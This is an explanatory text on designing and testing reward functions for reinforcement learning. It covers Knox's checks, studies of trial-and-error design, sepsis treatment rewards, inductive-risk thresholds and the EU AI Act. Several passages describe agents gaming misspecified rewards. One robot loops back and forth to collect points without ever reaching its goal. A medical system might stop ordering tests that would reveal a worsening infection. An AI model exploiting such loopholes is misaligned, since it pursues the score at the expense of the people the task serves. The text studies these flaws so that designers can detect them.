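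In the health app, Ruth might choose a coach that can tell her that her evening snacks are the problem. Besides asking that night whether she liked the advice, the team would ask three months later whether it had helped, and might ask her grandson about the alarms. These answers would be closer to what the team cares about but much harder to learn from. The team would have a handful of replies instead of thousands of taps, and by then a new job, a change of medicine or a bad winter could have affected her health more than the app's advice.

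## Testing whether a reward ranks outcomes as people would

A designer can test a reward function before training anything with it. The designer describes two trajectories, adds up the rewards along each, and checks whether the one people would choose has the higher return. The test works both for rewards written by hand and for rewards learned from people's answers.

### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first five has a flaw, while failing any of the last three is a warning that the designer should look more closely.

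| Check | How to run it | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Look for terms that reward a method, and ask for a proof or good argument that they leave the best policies unchanged | The behaviour with the highest return may be bad behaviour |
| Preference order | Pick two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way, and compare their returns | The reward ranks a worse outcome above a better one |
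| Indifference point | Find the chance of success at which a gamble scores the same as a safe option | The reward favours risks that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | Take a trained system's bad behaviour, edit out the bad part, and compare the two returns | The system gains by behaving badly |
| Missing outcomes | List what people care about in the task, and look for each item in the reward | The system can ruin the missing item at no cost |
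| Redundant terms | Look for two terms that measure the same outcome | Part of that outcome may count twice |
| Trial and error | Ask how the designer arrived at the terms and weights | The reward may suit only the algorithm that the designer used |
| Incomplete description | Look for the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a trajectory | The designer may not have thought the task through |

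The loophole check needs a trained system, or at least a good guess about what one would do. In one of Knox's examples, a robot on a grid earns 1 point for each step towards its goal and nothing for other steps. If it starts five steps away and walks straight there, it earns 5 points. If it first steps back and forward again ten times, it earns 15. It can keep adding points this way, so the highest-scoring policy never reaches the goal. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical loophole in which a system that loses points for bad test results, and also decides which tests to order, might stop ordering the blood tests that would reveal a worsening infection.

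### A crash halfway or a parked car

The designer should check preference order with a pair of trajectories that everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each stretch of road and loses 1 point for a crash. A car that crashes after four stretches has 3 points and the parked car has 0, so the reward ranks the crash higher.

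Published rewards have the same flaw. The reward that accompanied CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It takes away 2 points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 points for maximum collision damage, which is as much as the car earns for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Knox and colleagues calculate that on a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway earns 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points. The parked car earns 0.

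### The indifference point

A reward can put outcomes in the right order and still favour reckless gambles. Knox gives an example in which a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Let $p$ be the chance that a trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked score the same when

$$10p-50(1-p)=0$$

which gives $p=5/6$. This is the indifference point, and it means one crash for every five successful trips. A car that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks driving above staying parked even though one trip in ten ends in a crash.

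More generally, if $G$ stands for the return of each trajectory, the number of successes per crash at the indifference point is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{parked}}}$$

Few people have a feeling for such ratios, so Knox and colleagues convert them into distance. If a full trip is $L$ kilometres long and a crash comes halfway, the distance per collision is

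$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{2}\right)L$$

With trips of 10 km, the example gives 5.5 × 10 = 55 km per collision. If the designer wants no more than one crash per million successful trips, the ratio must be a million, so a crash must have a return of −10 million. The car would then have to cover about 10 million km per collision before driving scored better than staying parked.

The indifference point does not predict how often a trained car will crash, because driving more safely still raises its return. But the rewards for crashing and succeeding also determine how much crash risk the car will accept for any other gain. With a crash at −50 and a success at 10, one extra percentage point of crash risk lowers the expected return by 0.6 points. If the reward also gave 1 point for arriving early, the car would take that risk to save time.

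The same calculation works for the health app. The earlier reward for insulin doses gives −20 for a severe low, so its indifference point is 20 good days per severe low. If Ruth would accept the new dose only when severe lows came at least ten years apart, the penalty would have to be about −3,650.

### What published driving rewards allow

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely. They could do these calculations for nine of the ten, since collisions could not happen in the other one. Seven of the nine rewards ranked the crash above the parked car. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where the standards of real roads don't apply.

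The other two ranked the outcomes correctly but had very low indifference points. One was for crossing a junction. It gives 1 point for getting across, and subtracts 10 points for a collision and 0.01 points every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds, so its return is 0.8. The return is −1 for waiting until the 20-second limit and −10.1 for crashing halfway. The indifference point is about five crossings per crash, or 0.11 km per collision, because each crossing is 20 metres long. The penalty for waiting is much of the reason it is so low. If waiting until the limit had a return of 0 and the other returns stayed the same, the indifference point would be more than twelve crossings per crash.

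The remaining reward, for driving through crowds, had an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the police-reported rate for drivers of that age by 37. Even the stricter reward would rank driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that teenager's to rank driving above staying parked.

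These figures depend on assumed speeds and distances, and the very short routes lower them. Even if the returns were the same on a 10 km trip, the two indifference points would be roughly 56 and 256 km per collision, far below the drunk teenage driver's figure of about 2,000 km. The nine papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research projects, so they are not evidence about the rewards car makers use now.

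### When a heavy penalty stops the learning

Designers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low, since an agent that faces the full penalty early in training may learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest making the penalty lighter temporarily or starting with a policy that already drives fairly well.

Knox and colleagues also point out that no fixed light penalty solves the problem. A penalty light enough to get a beginner moving is too small for a competent driver, and the reward that defines the task should not depend on the learner's skill. This seems right in principle, though they leave it to future work to show that a car can learn well from a reward that passes their checks.

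Software can also undo a heavy penalty without the designer noticing. Some learning algorithms clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Knox warns about a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the penalty for a collision is only as large as the reward for arriving, and the indifference point falls from a million arrivals per collision to one. Designers should therefore run the checks on the rewards that the algorithm actually learns from.

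### Changing the reward until the behaviour looks right

Designers outside the driving field also tend to adjust a reward by hand until the trained system behaves well. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

To study the consequences, they used a simple game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

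Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and trained again, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07). A reward that produces good behaviour after training may therefore work only with one group of settings.

They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this game. Of these participants, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy failed for some positions of the food and water. One participant gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. These values rank the situations sensibly, but when the food and water are in opposite corners, the best policy is to stay hungry beside the water and collect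 0.5 at each step, because the agent may become thirsty on the long walk to the food.

That participant's mistake was typical. While working, 83 per cent of participants described choosing numbers by how good each situation was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how the rewards would add up. The preference order check would have caught the error, since it compares the totals for whole trajectories.

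Booth and colleagues also report that 68 per cent of participants (15 of the 22 whose work allowed the test) fitted their rewards too closely to their own choice of algorithm or settings. Each of them had tried and dropped a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person dropped a reward that scored 138,092 over 5,000 rounds of training and submitted one that scored 1,031. I put less weight on the 68 per cent than on the 53 per cent, because the threshold for "clearly better" was only 20,000 points, or four extra steps without hunger in each 200-step round. The study also covers only one small game in which everyone knows the correct score, whereas designers in medicine have no such score to compare their rewards with.

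Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may use it to tune temporary shaping rewards, as long as these stay separate from the reward that defines the task. A designer may also watch a trained system, realise that the original idea of success was wrong, and change the reward to match the new idea.

### A coefficient for agreement

The checks so far find particular errors. To measure how well a reward agrees with a person overall, Muslimani and colleagues propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and the designer ranks the same set by expected return. The coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

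$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts the pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ counts those tied only in the person's. The result runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. It stays the same if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, or if potential-based shaping is added to trajectories that begin in the same way.

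In the car example, the reward ranks a successful trip first, then the gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, then staying parked, then a certain crash. Most people would put staying parked above the gamble. The four items form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

The coefficient seems fairly good, even though the reward would send out a car likely to crash on one trip in ten. This is because it counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns a slightly late arrival or a death. A designer could also raise it to 0.88 by adding ten easy pairs that the reward gets right. The list of pairs that the reward gets wrong is therefore more useful than the coefficient alone.

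Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, again with Hungry Thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from an expert, and had to choose the better of two rewards. With only the rewards to look at, they picked the one that led to better performance 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent with the coefficient, and to 95 per cent when they also had a chart of the two rankings. They found the task much less demanding with this help. They also seemed to finish sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant and did not include the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

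The "expert" in this study was the game's scoring rule, so the ranking contained no human mistakes or doubts. The study also tested choosing between two finished rewards, which is easier than writing one. Still, the coefficient from 12 trajectories was close to the coefficient from 1,200, and a nurse or patient could rank 12 in one sitting. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that differ widely in behaviour, since a reward may rank ordinary days correctly but misrank unusual ones.

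### How the choice of reward changed sepsis treatment

When several rewards look reasonable and experts disagree about which is best, a designer can train the same system on each and compare the results, which is a form of sensitivity testing. Researchers have explored this most fully for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses and timing. Because testing doses on patients would be dangerous, researchers train their systems on hospital records.

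Researchers have used three main kinds of reward, one of which depends only on whether the patient survives for 90 days. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) defends this reward on the grounds that survival is what matters to patients. The system gets +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. This is hard to misinterpret, but it gives the algorithm only one piece of information per patient, and it scores a survivor who needs dialysis for life the same as one who recovers fully.

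*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) gives rewards during treatment based on changes in the patient's SOFA score, which doctors use to grade organ failure, and in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. It then adds 15 points if the patient survives the stay in intensive care and subtracts 15 if the patient dies.

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a model to predict each patient's risk of death and rewarded reductions in that risk. If $f$ is the predicted risk before a treatment step and $f'$ the risk after it, the reward is

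$$r=\log\frac{f}{1-f}-\log\frac{f'}{1-f'}$$

The risk reward gives about 1.39 points when a patient's predicted risk falls from 50 to 20 per cent. Riachi and colleagues object that the predictions reflect how doctors treated the patients in the records, and may be wrong for patients whom the new system treats differently. They also note that neither the organ-failure reward nor the risk reward has the potential-based form. Neither is therefore guaranteed to favour the same treatments as a reward based on survival alone.

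In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) trained a system on 21,189 stays in intensive care, first with a reward only for survival to discharge and then with an added reward for lowering the predicted risk of death. With the added reward, the average amount of fluid it recommended fell from 485 to 419 millilitres per four hours. It also recommended vasopressors less often for patients with sepsis or septic shock, although in sepsis without shock it chose the higher doses slightly more often. The share of doctors' decisions that it rated as clearly worse than its own fell from 69.9 to 64.0 per cent.

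Liu and colleagues think the system moved closer to the doctors because the added reward resembles their short-term goal of stabilising the patient. Moving closer to the doctors doesn't make the second reward better, since the doctors may be wrong and no patient received the recommended doses. But changing the reward alone produced a 14 per cent change in fluid, which is large enough to matter.

Riachi and colleagues describe a more alarming case, in which a policy trained on organ-failure scores recommended less treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and the patients' scores stayed high, so the algorithm associated heavy treatment with low reward. It had no examples of what happens to very sick patients who go untreated. Both the reward and the missing data contributed to the error, and the designer could not have found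 the cause by reading the reward formula.

In a sensitivity test, chance differences between training runs can look like effects of the reward. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, varied the reward, the length of the time steps, the information about past treatment and the type of network. In a separate test, they changed only the random seed used for training. Each change affected the recommended treatments. If two rewards lead to different doses, a designer therefore has to retrain several times with each reward to find out how much of the difference is due to chance.

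### Sepsis rewards in 2025 and 2026

Many newer studies have kept the organ-failure score, SOFA, and adjusted it. *medDreamer* (2025) still combines SOFA, lactate and survival, with weights that clinicians set in advance. *TECM* (2025) smooths out the sudden jumps in the original score. A patient with a platelet count of 102 gets the same SOFA points for clotting as one with 149, but a patient with 99 gets an extra point. Smoothing makes the reward respond to small changes, but it doesn't show whether SOFA measures the right thing.

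The reward in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the clinical definition of SOFA, which grades the heart and circulation partly by the dose of vasopressor. In the original SOFA score, low blood pressure without the drug adds 1 point, and a high dose of the drug adds 4. Higher scores are worse, so a system could improve the score at once by withdrawing the drug from a patient in shock. The patient's other organs would probably suffer later and raise the score again, but whether that outweighs the immediate gain depends on the details of the reward. A designer could find out with the preference order check, by comparing a patient in shock who gets the drug with one who doesn't.

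*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) takes lactate out of the weighted sum and makes it a separate safety limit. It also measures how often the system increases treatment when a patient gets worse, which directly tests for the failure that Riachi and colleagues describe.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) make the largest departure in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, where they learn a reward from the summaries that doctors write when patients leave hospital. They used a language model to score each patient's course from 1, for a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for a good recovery. They then turned the scores into comparisons between patients and learned a reward from them with a Bradley-Terry model. To isolate the effect of the reward, they trained every policy with the same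 algorithm and settings. Policies trained on the new reward were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, with about the same mortality as policies trained on outcome-based rewards. These are estimates from past records, but they suggest that the summaries contain information about recovery that a survival reward misses.

After learning the reward, Tan and colleagues use a tanh function to limit each step's value to between −1 and 1. This preserves the order of single steps but can reverse the order of totals. For example, a trajectory with rewards of 3 and 0 has a higher total than one with rewards of 1 and 1, but after a standard tanh the totals are about 1.0 and 1.5. A designer who transforms rewards this way should compare whole trajectories again afterwards.

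### Errors that designers and judges share

All these checks compare a reward with what somebody believes, so they can't reveal a mistake the judges share. Suppose the designer and a panel of doctors think that a patient with better oxygen levels is doing better. The doctors rank 12 patients by oxygen level, a reward based on oxygen levels produces the same ranking, and the coefficient is 1. But Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which improving oxygen levels, blood pressure or urine output led to worse long-term survival. They add that experienced doctors often remind junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best treatment.

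Adding more judges doesn't help if they all rely on the same information. Tan and colleagues compared the language model's scores for 150 of the discharge summaries with those of three clinicians, which tests whether the model scores a summary as a doctor would. If the summary leaves out that the patient went home confused and unable to cook, the model and all three clinicians may score it too high.

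Ruth's care team could make the same kind of mistake. People sometimes sleep through severe low blood sugar and remember only a quiet night. If Ruth, her nurse and the designer all rank nights without an alarm above nights with one, a reward that favours quiet nights will match their judgement. A glucose sensor worn overnight could show that they were wrong, but only a trial with patients could show whether the app's dosing keeps people healthier.

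## Working out how much caution the stakes require

No test can make an assumption about people certain, so a designer has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Suppose a pilot of the health app finds that patients who log a meal go on to eat it 97 times in 100. The team could reasonably use the logs to avoid sending exercise prompts at mealtimes. It should not let a pump give insulin based on the same logs, because insulin without food can cause severe low blood sugar, which is far worse than a missed exercise prompt.

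### Rudner's argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of harm from acting on a claim that turns out to be false. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that this risk makes ethical judgments part of science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. We would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked the question in those terms.

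Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses; they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Several decisions can also depend on the same hypothesis. For example, people might give a batch of polio vaccine to children or to animals, and no single level of confidence that it is free of live virus suits both uses.

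Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 97 per cent has accepted another hypothesis, that 97 per cent is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that being 97 per cent confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. Jeffrey seems right about that, but scientists also have to make choices before they have any probability to report.

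Douglas extended the argument to those choices in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) and later in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. The 2000 article describes how pathologists examined, on three occasions, the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin and counted different numbers of cancers. A pathologist who calls borderline tissue cancerous will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. How she classifies such tissue affects every probability later calculated from the slides.

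The app's analysts face the same difficulty. A glucose sensor can give a falsely low reading when the wearer lies on it during sleep, so the analysts have to decide whether a brief dip at 3 a.m. was real. If they discard every doubtful dip, the estimated rate of severe lows will fall, and readers of the final figure won't know why.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Her case rests partly on how advisers have to communicate. If a scale offers only "likely" and "very likely", for example, an adviser whose confidence falls between them must decide which way to err.

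Rudner's conclusion applies even more clearly to a reward designer. A scientist can publish a probability and stop there, but a reward function has to score a logged meal in some definite way, and the system will act on that score thousands of times without human review. A designer could keep several possible rewards and have the system account for the uncertainty, but would still have to choose which rewards to include and how much doubt should stop the system from acting.

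Jeffrey's advice is still useful within a team. The analysts should record the 97 per cent and how they reached it, rather than just mark the assumption as accepted. A colleague who adds the pump two years later will then see that the evidence was good enough only for exercise prompts.

### How sure a designer needs to be

Let $p$ be the probability that an assumption is right. Let $b$ be the benefit of acting on it if it is right and $h$ the harm if it is wrong, both compared with not acting. The expected value of acting is $pb-(1-p)h$, and the value of not acting is 0. Acting is therefore better when $pb>(1-p)h$, which rearranges to

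$$p>\frac{h}{h+b}$$

This calculation is the same as the one for a self-driving car's indifference point, except that the designer's confidence in an assumption replaces the chance of a successful trip. The confidence required depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit.

| Harm ÷ benefit | Confidence needed | Possible use of the meal logs | Logged meals in a row that patients must eat |
|---|---|---|---|
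| 1 | 50% | Timing exercise prompts | 5 |
| 99 | 99% | Suggesting a dose that the patient checks | About 300 |
| 9,999 | 99.99% | Giving insulin automatically | About 30,000 |

The last column gives the amount of evidence needed to support each level of confidence. If patients ate only 99 per cent of the meals they logged, there would be a less than 5 per cent chance that 300 logged meals in a row had all been eaten. The pilot's 97 out of 100 is easily good enough for exercise prompts but falls short for both of the other uses. Even the 5 per cent threshold is a choice of the kind Rudner described, and he quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

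People will disagree about how the harm of a severe low compares with the benefit of a well-timed dose, but the team needs to settle such a disagreement only if it affects whether the evidence is strong enough. If the harm is between 2,000 and 20,000 times the benefit, the required confidence is between 99.95 and 99.995 per cent, and the pilot's evidence falls short of even the lower figure.

### What it is worth to check first

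The team can also postpone the decision and find out whether the assumption is right. If a check always gave the correct answer, the team would act only when the assumption was true, with an expected value of $pb$. Without the check, it gets the better of acting and not acting. The difference is the most that any check could be worth:

$$pb-\max\left(0,\;pb-(1-p)h\right)=\min\left((1-p)h,\;pb\right)$$

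If the team would otherwise have acted, the check prevents an expected harm of $(1-p)h$ from being wrong. If the team would otherwise have held back, the check may show that it can go ahead, which is worth $pb$ on average. These amounts are equal at the threshold, so for a given benefit and harm, checking is worth most when the team is undecided between acting and holding back. A real check makes errors, so it is worth less than this.

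The next table applies the formula to the four assumptions in the app's successive versions, using invented numbers. Benefits and harms are in points per patient.

| Assumption | $p$ | $b$ | $h$ | Confidence needed | Decision without a check | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More steps mean the patient is better off | 80% | 1 | 1 | 50% | Act | 0.2 |
| A tap on "taken" means she swallowed the tablet | 95% | 1 | 9 | 90% | Act | 0.45 |
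| She will check the suggested dose | 95% | 5 | 495 | 99% | Hold back | 4.75 |
| She accepts the pump's balance of risks | 99% | 10 | 99,990 | 99.99% | Hold back | 9.9 |

For exercise prompts, a long questionnaire could easily annoy Ruth enough to outweigh the 0.2 points it might save, so it makes more sense to send the prompts and see whether she mutes them. For medicine reminders, the team would be justified in acting but should still count some patients' tablets, because the results of one study can be used for every user. With 10,000 patients, the study could be worth up to 4,500 points.

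It makes sense to hold back on dose advice until the team has watched patients use it, perhaps in a simulator with some deliberately odd suggestions to see who notices. For the pump, the team can easily check part of the assumption by explaining the risks to Ruth and asking her, but only evidence from patients can show whether the team has told her the right risks.

Checking the pump is worth only 9.9 points because the formula assumes the team won't launch without a check, so a check can add only the benefit of a useful feature. If the company intends to launch anyway, the check could prevent an expected harm of 0.01 × 99,990, or about 1,000 points per patient. Checking is therefore about a hundred times more valuable in that case, provided that the company will act on a bad result.

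### Harm that nobody can undo

The threshold assumes that the team decides only once. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a piece of wild land. A planner can wait and still build later, but can't restore the wilderness after building. Keeping the option open has value even for a planner who doesn't mind taking risks, as long as new information may arrive in the meantime.

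Suppose a new dosing feature will bring a patient 1 point of benefit a month for a year if the team's assumption is right. If the assumption is wrong, the feature will do 60 points of harm that nobody can stop once it has started. The team is 90 per cent sure, and the threshold for acting is 60/72, or 83 per cent, so by the formula the team should act. But a study will show within three months whether the assumption is right.

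| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, harm irreversible | 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 60 | 4.8 |
| Wait three months for the study | 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |
| Start now, harm of 5 points a month that stops when the team switches the feature off | 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 15 | 9.3 |

Waiting is better if the harm is irreversible, even though the team has passed the threshold, but starting now is better if switching the feature off would stop the harm. The case for waiting also depends on the study teaching someone something, because otherwise three months of waiting would only lose three months of benefit.

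Delay can also do irreversible harm. Ruth's kidneys may get worse while she waits for better dosing, and a later version of the app won't repair them. Some facts about a system also only become clear when people use it, so the team may learn more from a small trial than from waiting.

### Who bears the harm, and how many at once

The formula subtracts one person's harm from another person's benefit as if one person received both. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, points out that in a loan decision the applicant wants approval, the lender wants to approve only people likely to repay, and society wants different groups to be treated fairly. The usual measure of error reflects the lender's interests. A company that calculates the pump's threshold from its own revenue and legal costs will make a similar mistake, and will probably set the threshold much too low for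 Ruth.

The team should therefore calculate a threshold for each group of people. For anyone who gains nothing, $b$ is 0 and the threshold is $h/(h+0)=1$, so only certainty would be enough. Nobody could drive past a pedestrian under that rule, but it does show that a benefit to the passengers cannot by itself justify the risk to the pedestrian. Something else must justify it, such as her consent, a strict limit on the risk or rules that protect her as much as anyone. Varshney suggests limiting how much greater the risk of harm may be for a protected group, such as a racial minority, than for everyone else.

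The number of users drops out of the formula because it multiplies the benefit and the harm equally. But it matters whether errors about different users are independent. If 10,000 patients have different doctors and each doctor has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a patient's wishes, about 100 patients will get the wrong treatment. If all 10,000 have the same pump and its designer has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging what patients want, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them will get the wrong treatment, and otherwise none will. The average is 100 patients in both cases, but a shared error could overwhelm the hospitals, and there would be no patients whose pumps used a different reward to show that something was wrong.

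Varshney argues that average performance is a good guide when a system makes millions of small decisions, as when a website picks news stories, but that a model diagnosing only a handful of patients may do far worse on them than its average suggests. The pump makes millions of decisions, but its designer chooses the reward only once, so no other choices can balance a bad one.

### When nobody knows the probability

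Varshney defines safety as reducing both risk and uncertainty about harmful events. He calls it risk when we know the probabilities and can calculate an average, and uncertainty when we don't know them, often because the data contain few or no cases like the one that matters. In his view, medical diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing can cause serious harm and involve a lot of uncertainty, while choosing news stories or compressing video involves little of either.

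One of his remedies borrows from the safety margins that engineers build into bridges. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown fact, $R(a,\theta)$ for the expected harm of design $a$, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest harm that a designer who knew $\theta$ could achieve. The designer picks the $a$ that makes the worst shortfall as small as possible:

$$\min_a\max_\theta\left[R(a,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\right]$$

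Suppose the team doesn't know whether patients wake up when the alarm sounds. A tight blood sugar target does 2 points of harm if they wake and 40 if they sleep through it. A looser target does 6 points if they wake and 10 if they don't. The tight target is the better choice if patients wake, but does 30 points more harm than the looser one if they don't. The looser target is never more than 4 points worse than the best choice, so the rule selects it without using the probability that patients wake.

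The team could also work out the threshold first, then ask whether the true figure is above it. The tight target does less harm on average only if more than 88 per cent of patients wake, and a nurse may be sure that the true figure is lower without being able to say what it is. This works well for thresholds like 88 per cent but badly for 99.99 per cent, because nobody can tell by intuition whether a belief deserves 99.9 or 99.99 per cent confidence, and at these stakes the difference matters a great deal.

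### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with unknown probabilities through the precautionary principle. In the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is modest, since it rules out only one excuse for delay. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, went further by calling for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

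Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. If a regulator delays a new drug to be safe, some patients it would have saved will die. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Holding back the insulin pump would leave patients to work out their own doses, and they make mistakes too. Anyone the pump injures can sue, but a patient who has severe low blood sugar without it won't know that it could have helped her. Sunstein still accepted a narrower principle for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

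In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel defends precaution and argues that a usable version of the principle must specify how serious the harm must be, how much evidence of the threat is needed, and which precaution to take. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same version of the principle would not also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring the less burdensome of the consistent precautions.

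Suppose the team adopts the rule that any plausible threat of death calls for precaution. The rule can't justify banning the pump if the ban would also plausibly cause deaths because patients would have to dose themselves. It can justify a fixed maximum dose, as long as the maximum is high enough for patients who need a lot of insulin.

Steel's reply answers the charge that precaution is incoherent, but it doesn't specify how much harm or evidence should trigger the rule, so the team still has to answer Rudner's question. Sunstein's criticism also applies to the threshold formula if a team counts only the harms of acting, so $b$ should include every severe low that the pump would prevent.

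### The EU AI Act

Calculating a threshold for every assumption takes a lot of work, and the company that does it also wants to sell the product. Governments and engineers therefore sort systems into a few grades and attach requirements to each.

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores exams or controls robot-assisted surgery, are legal but must meet detailed requirements. For limited-risk systems, the law mostly requires that people be told they are AI, and it does not regulate minimal-risk systems.

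The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, so they do not yet apply in December 2026.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
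| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay came partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

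AI counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess that product. A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people or property.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published shortly before the July amendments, illustrate the difference with household heating. Software that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though safety is not its purpose. Software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component if the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill.

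The company defines the system's purpose, so it can describe a risky product as a convenience. The failure test limits this, because it depends on how the product behaves. But it is not obvious that a misspecified reward counts as a failure, because a system that perfectly maximises a bad reward is working as designed. The guidelines list incorrect outputs and programming errors among the possible failures, and one of their examples is a crop sprayer that optimises its use of chemicals without adequately accounting for people nearby. The sprayer's flaw is an omission from its objective, which suggests that the Commission means to include such cases, though a company that looks only for broken parts would still miss them.

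### Medical device classes

European law also sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The class depends on the device's intended purpose and inherent risks, and higher classes face stricter requirements and assessment by an outside body, according to *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro*, a summary by the law firm Crowell. Under the current Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

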